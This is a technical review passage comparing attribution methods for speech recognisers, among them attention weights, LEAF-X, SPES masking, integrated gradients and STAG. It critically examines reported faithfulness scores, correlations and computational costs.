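Shen and colleagues studied classifiers built on a single network and say they judged reliability only along the time axis, so their results do not show whether a map would consistently highlight the second formant of a vowel. They also acknowledge that a reliable method must still pass a test of whether its maps are correct.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published the same test for a recogniser that outputs text. *Listening with Attention*, which studies recognisers, warns that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients may be unstable under small changes to the input, but it cites earlier work for this and does not test it by retraining a model.

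Retrained copies of a speech recogniser can produce different transcripts, which would complicate comparing their maps. Researchers could compare maps only for tokens that all copies produce, and supply the same earlier tokens to each copy, as SPES already does. Papi and colleagues' figures imply roughly 86 seconds per recording for their smallest model. At that rate, SPES maps of 100 recordings for nine copies would take about 21 hours. Researchers could first check how well SPES agrees with itself by computing the maps twice for one copy, with new random masks the second time, which would take less than five hours.

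## Gradients, masks and attention compared on recent recognisers

Few studies have run gradient and masking methods on the same modern recogniser. *Listening with Attention*, by Ravi Ranjan and colleagues, compares LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and time masking on Whisper-large-v3 and NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen-2.5B, which passes the output of a speech encoder to a large language model. It also tests methods that read importance from the model's attention weights. One of these, the researchers' own LEAF-X, did best.

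### Attention weights as a map

Each time Whisper's decoder writes a token, it takes weighted averages of the encoder's output, a sequence of vectors that each stand for a short stretch of sound. The weight of position $t$ is

$$a_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_s \exp(q \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})},$$

where the decoder computes the vector $q$ from the text so far, $k_t$ comes from the encoder's output at position $t$, and $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The weights are positive and add up to 1. This mechanism is cross-attention. Every decoder layer contains several attention heads, each with its own $q$ and $k$, so one token has many sets of weights.

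The model computes these weights anyway, so using them as an attribution map takes very little extra computation. But a weight shows only how much information a head takes from a position, not whether later layers use that information. The encoder has also blended each position with its surroundings, which researchers call context mixing, so the vector at the time of "soap" may contain information about "hands".

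### How LEAF-X builds its map

LEAF-X tries to correct raw attention in four ways. It first favours heads that concentrate on a few positions. The entropy of a head, $H = -\sum_t a_t \log a_t$, is 0 if all the weight is on one position and $\log T$ if the weight is spread evenly over all $T$ positions. The head's own weight is

$$w = \left(1 - \frac{H}{\log T}\right)^{1/\tau},$$

with the setting $\tau$ usually at 1. With 1,000 positions, a head that spreads its attention evenly over 10 of them gets a weight of 0.67, and one that spreads it over 100 gets 0.33. A head that puts everything on one position gets 1, even if that position has nothing to do with the word.

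LEAF-X then combines the layers by rollout, which multiplies their attention matrices to trace influence from layer to layer. The paper does not specify the exact matrices and allows any equivalent approximation. The third correction multiplies each attention weight by the absolute value of the derivative of the token's log-probability with respect to that weight, so attention that hardly affects the token counts for little. The pseudocode applies this correction before the entropy weighting. Finally, LEAF-X switches off one layer's attention to the audio at a time and measures how much the token's probability falls. Layers with a larger effect receive more weight in the final map.

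LEAF-X gives each token one score per frame, with no frequency axis. It is partly a gradient method and partly a perturbation method, although it perturbs the network instead of the sound.

Ranjan and colleagues tested Whisper on audiobooks and Canary-Qwen on TED talks. In the table, deletion measures how much of the token's probability remains after the highest-scored frames are removed, so lower is better. Localisation is the overlap between the top frames and the word's position according to forced alignment. Stability is the similarity between maps before and after a slight change to the recording, such as mild noise or a small shift in time.

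| Method | Whisper: deletion | Localisation | Stability | Canary-Qwen: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| SHAP | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Time masking | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Raw attention | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Relevance passed back through attention | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| "SaCo" | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
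| LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.48 |

Among the perturbation methods, time masking ranks above integrated gradients, while LIME and SHAP rank below them. Neither gradient methods nor perturbation methods are better as a group on these results. How a method chooses its masks seems to matter at least as much as whether it uses masks.

### Problems with the comparison

The gap of 0.05 between integrated gradients and time masking is within the spread that the paper reports for deletion scores, an "estimated" standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07. The paper attributes this spread to "utterances/seeds", which could mean variation between recordings or between complete runs. If it is between recordings, an average over many recordings is much more precise and the gap may be real. If it is between runs, chance could easily produce the gap. Canary-Qwen shows the same gap in the same direction, which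 slightly favours a real difference.

Even a real difference might come from the deletion test, because it hides stretches of time, as time masking does. The paper also omits the number of masks used for LIME and SHAP and the reference input for integrated gradients. Both can change the maps considerably, and too few masks alone could put LIME last.

The percentage differences between scores are also hard to interpret, because Ranjan and colleagues rescaled each measure with fixed minimum and maximum values that they do not report. Rescaling keeps the order of the methods but changes these percentages. LEAF-X's score of 0.45 is 31 per cent below the 0.65 of integrated gradients. If a higher minimum had lowered every score by 0.3, the two scores would be 0.15 and 0.35, a difference of 57 per cent.

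The LEAF-X abstract claims "32% improved faithfulness" without naming a baseline. On Whisper's deletion scores, LEAF-X improves on LIME by 38 per cent, SHAP by 34, integrated gradients by 31, time masking by 25 and SaCo, the strongest competitor, by about 12. None of these matches the claimed figure exactly. The abstract also claims a gain of 35 to 39 per cent in sparsity, which does match the comparison with integrated gradients on the two models, so the faithfulness figure may rest on a similar baseline.

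The meaning of "SaCo" is also unclear. The paper describes it as a gradient-weighted form of attention rollout, but the source it cites, *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024), uses SaCo to grade maps rather than produce them. SaCo sorts an image's pixels into groups by score, hides each group separately and compares every pair of groups. It adds the difference between their scores if hiding the higher-scored group lowers the model's confidence more, and subtracts it otherwise. Suppose three groups have total scores of 6, 3 and 1, and hiding them lowers the model's confidence by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. Comparing the first group with the other two gives +3 and +5, but comparing the second with the third gives −2, because hiding the second lowers confidence less. The grade is the sum of these values divided by the sum of their absolute values, 6/10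 = 0.6.

Wu, Kang and colleagues found that using gradients and combining several layers make attention maps more faithful, so the SaCo baseline may be a method based on those findings. If so, it should resemble LEAF-X without the entropy weighting. But that version of LEAF-X scored 0.57 on deletion, hardly better than raw attention, while SaCo scored 0.51. Implementation differences that the paper does not describe must explain the difference in scores.

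The deletion column is based on the "area over the perturbation curve". The same image study gives the usual convention, in which higher is better because the area grows with the damage. *Listening with Attention* defines its score through the drop in log-probability but treats lower as better. If the formula is taken literally, LIME ranks first. More probably, the paper reports the area under the curve of remaining confidence, which would fit its other results. The published code may show which measure was used.

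Those other results agree with each other almost too well. The paper uses five measures on two models, and all ten columns rank the eight methods in the same order, except for the top two places for localisation. On images, Wu, Kang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.48 between four common measures intended to assess faithfulness. Averages over a whole dataset should agree more than scores for single images, and a sharp peak on the right word could improve a method's scores on several measures at once. But the caption of one supplementary table says that its values "follow the trend of the main component ablation", which leaves some doubt about whether they are all measurements. An independent replication would be more useful than further analysis of these tables.

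The comparison leaves out SPES. The paper cites the phoneme study that used SPES but mistakes the study's masking maps for gradient maps. All the maps in the comparison cover time only, so it doesn't assess the ability of integrated gradients and masks to show which frequencies matter.

### How closely attention follows SPES maps

Papi and colleagues compared attention with SPES directly. They used their English recogniser and the two larger models, which also translate between English and Italian. SPES maps have a frequency axis that attention maps lack, so the team kept only the highest SPES score in each of the encoder's 40-millisecond steps. They then correlated the two maps over all tokens and time steps of a recording.

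Single attention heads agreed poorly with the SPES maps. In the English recogniser, their correlations with the maps ranged from −0.02 to 0.52 and were lowest in the first two layers. Averaging over heads improved the agreement. In the last layer, the eight heads had individual correlations between 0.32 and 0.52, and their average had a correlation of 0.59.

The researchers made a second set of maps by hiding steps of the encoder's output instead of patches of the spectrogram. Cross-attention operates on that output, so context mixing in the encoder should not affect this comparison. The table gives the correlations for attention averaged over all heads and layers, with the models in order of size.

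| Task | With spectrogram maps | With encoder-output maps |
|---|---|---|
| English recognition | 0.58, 0.63, 0.62 | 0.75, 0.71, 0.72 |
| Italian recognition | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.59, 0.57 |
| English to Italian | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.66, 0.68 |
| Italian to English | 0.49, 0.49 | 0.52, 0.63 |

Papi and colleagues conclude that attention accounts for 49 to 63 per cent of the relevance of the input and 52 to 75 per cent of the relevance of the encoder's output. These percentages are correlations multiplied by 100, but a correlation is not a share. The usual measure of shared variation is the square of the correlation, which gives 24 to 40 per cent for the input and 27 to 57 per cent for the encoder's output. By that measure, the whole range for the input is below the half stated in the paper's title, *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation*.

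The reference maps come from SPES, which is itself an attribution method, and its errors lower the correlation. The authors call it a "silver reference" and acknowledge that it may contain errors. If two SPES maps of the same recording, made with different random masks, correlated at 0.64, even a perfect measure of relevance could correlate with either of them at no more than 0.8, the square root of 0.64. The study does not report how well SPES agrees with itself. Part of the difference between the two columns may also come from the loss of the frequency axis, which affects only the spectrogram maps, so the difference may not be due to context mixing alone.

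The deletion test does not use SPES as ground truth. On the English recogniser, attention scored 41.2 and SPES maps reduced to time scored 52.9, where higher is better. SPES had an advantage because both it and the test write zeros into the spectrogram.

This result seems to conflict with *Listening with Attention*, in which raw attention did slightly better than time masking. The difference there was only 0.02, less than the stated spread. SPES also uses 20,000 masks with carefully chosen patches, so it is probably a stronger method than plain time masking. Nobody appears to have compared LEAF-X with SPES, even with SPES maps reduced to the time axis.

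### Recognisers built on language models

Newer systems, such as Canary-Qwen, often use a general-purpose language model as the decoder and feed it the speech as extra tokens. Attention in these models is harder to interpret because the same heads attend to the speech, the written prompt and the transcript so far.

Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, looked for induction heads in recognisers built by training only a small network to connect Whisper's encoder to an unchanged language model. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text has just reached "A" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and makes the model more likely to output it. In speech recognition, the spoken words act as the first occurrence and the transcript as the repetition.

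The researchers used random repeated text, not speech, to pick each model's ten strongest induction heads. When they blocked these heads from attending to the speech, the word error rate rose from between 3.3 and 3.6 per cent to between 7.1 and 8.3 in Llama, and from about 4 to between 23 and 54 in Gemma, depending on the training run. It rose only slightly in Ministral. Blocking ten random heads in the same layers changed almost nothing.

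The attention of the strongest induction heads peaked on the word the model was writing for 64 to 76 per cent of the tokens. The attention of the same number of heads, chosen for attending most to the audio, did so for only 45 to 56 per cent. The strongest induction heads are therefore a better guide to where in the audio a word came from.

Some attention heads also work against each other. In each model, Fedorchenko and Alumäe found a pair that attends to the same speech but adds nearly opposite signals to the network, so the second head subtracts from the first. In an invented example, the first head puts 0.5 of its attention on the relevant word and 0.5 on irrelevant sound. The second puts 0.25 on the word, 0.5 on the irrelevant sound and 0.25 on text, and its signal is 0.8 times as strong. The pair's net effect is $0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.3$ for the word and $0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.5 =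 0.1$ for the irrelevant sound, so 75 per cent of the net effect from sound comes from the word. Averaging the two attention maps would give the word only 43 per cent of the attention on sound.

Blocking heads one at a time is also misleading. In Llama, blocking the first head of the pair raised the word error rate to between 45 and 56 per cent, while blocking both left it between 3.8 and 7.2 per cent. Most of the added errors came from the second head, whose signal no longer had anything to cancel. LEAF-X avoids this problem because it switches off whole layers, and both heads are in the same layer. But its gradient step takes absolute values, so it would add the second head's contribution where the model subtracts it.

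Concentrated attention can also be a sign that the model is inventing text. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, show a head in Voxtral-3B whose attention follows the speech from left to right during a correct transcription but collapses onto the first frames during an invented one. The entropy weighting in LEAF-X would give the collapsed head a high weight. *Listening with Attention* reports that invented words tend to have diffuse maps, but it gives only selected examples and no counts.

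Waldendorf and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise invented transcripts from such patterns. For Voxtral-3B on parliamentary speeches, its average precision over all thresholds was 0.67 using only the balance of attention between audio and earlier text, compared with 0.44 for the model's own uncertainty. The advantage was smaller for Qwen-2-Audio, at up to 0.58 against 0.49, and on noisy telephone calls that model's uncertainty worked better than attention (0.69 against 0.61). Attention therefore contains some information about whether a transcript is based on the audio, even where it is a poor guide to which parts of the audio the model used.

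Two other studies use perturbation or Shapley values instead. *Listening or Reading?* (2025) examines models that first transcribe speech and then translate it. It uses value zeroing, which blanks the content of one token inside the network, to test whether the translation depends on the speech or on the transcript. It describes this method as more reliable than attention weights. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) calculates Shapley values for every generated token to compare the contributions of sound and video in recognisers that also take video of the speaker's lips as input.

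The widest recent comparison concerns descriptions of sounds rather than transcripts. *What Did the MLLM Hear?* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) introduces STAG, which explains captions such as "a dog barks while it rains". STAG scores each moment by how strongly the model's internal state at that moment indicates the word being explained. It scores each of ten frequency bands by removing that band from the whole recording and measuring the drop in the word's probability. It then multiplies the two profiles, so a time-frequency cell scores highly if both its moment and its band do.

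This needs only ten masked runs, but multiplying the time and frequency profiles would be a serious limitation for speech. In "soap", the evidence is at high frequencies during the /s/ and at low frequencies during the vowel. The two profiles would mark both bands and both moments, so their product would also highlight low frequencies during the /s/ and high frequencies during the vowel.

Cascone and colleagues measured how well each method's map overlapped with the annotated time of a sound. Across four datasets, STAG reached 39 to 54 per cent, Grad-CAM 30 to 34 and raw attention only 1 to 2. Attention's low score may reflect the shape of its maps as much as their position. An automatic threshold determined which moments counted as highlighted, so if an attention map has one very tall spike, only the spike passes. Another gradient method, Layer-CAM, scored zero throughout because its maps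 were too flat for any moment to pass the threshold.

They also deleted the regions that STAG had highlighted, which on average made up 26 per cent of the spectrogram and 37 per cent of its energy. On geometric average, the probability of the words for the deleted sound fell to about 40 per cent of its original value, and the probability of the words for other sounds fell to about 57 per cent. The maps are therefore somewhat selective, but the researchers did not delete random or equally loud regions for comparison.

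### The cost of a map

Extracting attention takes almost no extra computation. Papi and colleagues did it while their models transcribed the test recordings, which took minutes. The SPES maps took more than a day, even for the smallest model. Ranjan and colleagues recommend that future comparisons report running times but do not report their own.

One masked run covers every token in the sentence if the earlier tokens are held fixed, as in SPES. A gradient method needs a separate backward pass for each token, because each token has its own score. The table gives estimates of the computation needed for a 30-token transcript, assuming a backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes.

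| Method | Model runs | Equivalent in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1 forward | 1 |
| STAG | 1 ordinary and 10 masked | 11 |
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 30 backward | 61 |
| Time masking, 100 slices | 1 ordinary and 100 masked | 101 |
| LEAF-X with all steps | 1 forward, 30 backward, up to 960 with a layer off | up to 1,021 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 50 forward, 1,500 backward | 3,050 |
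| SPES, spectrogram map only | 20,000 masked | 20,000 |

The LEAF-X figure is based on Whisper-large-v3's 32 decoder layers and the paper's count of one run per layer and token. With the transcript fixed, a single run with a layer switched off would give the loss for all 30 tokens, so 32 runs should be enough and the total would fall to about 93. LEAF-X's backward passes also need less compute than assumed in the table, because they can stop at the decoder.

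For a whole sentence, SPES takes about six or seven times as much compute as integrated gradients. The difference is much larger for a single word, where integrated gradients need 50 forward and 50 backward passes, equivalent to 150 forward passes, while SPES still needs all 20,000 masks.
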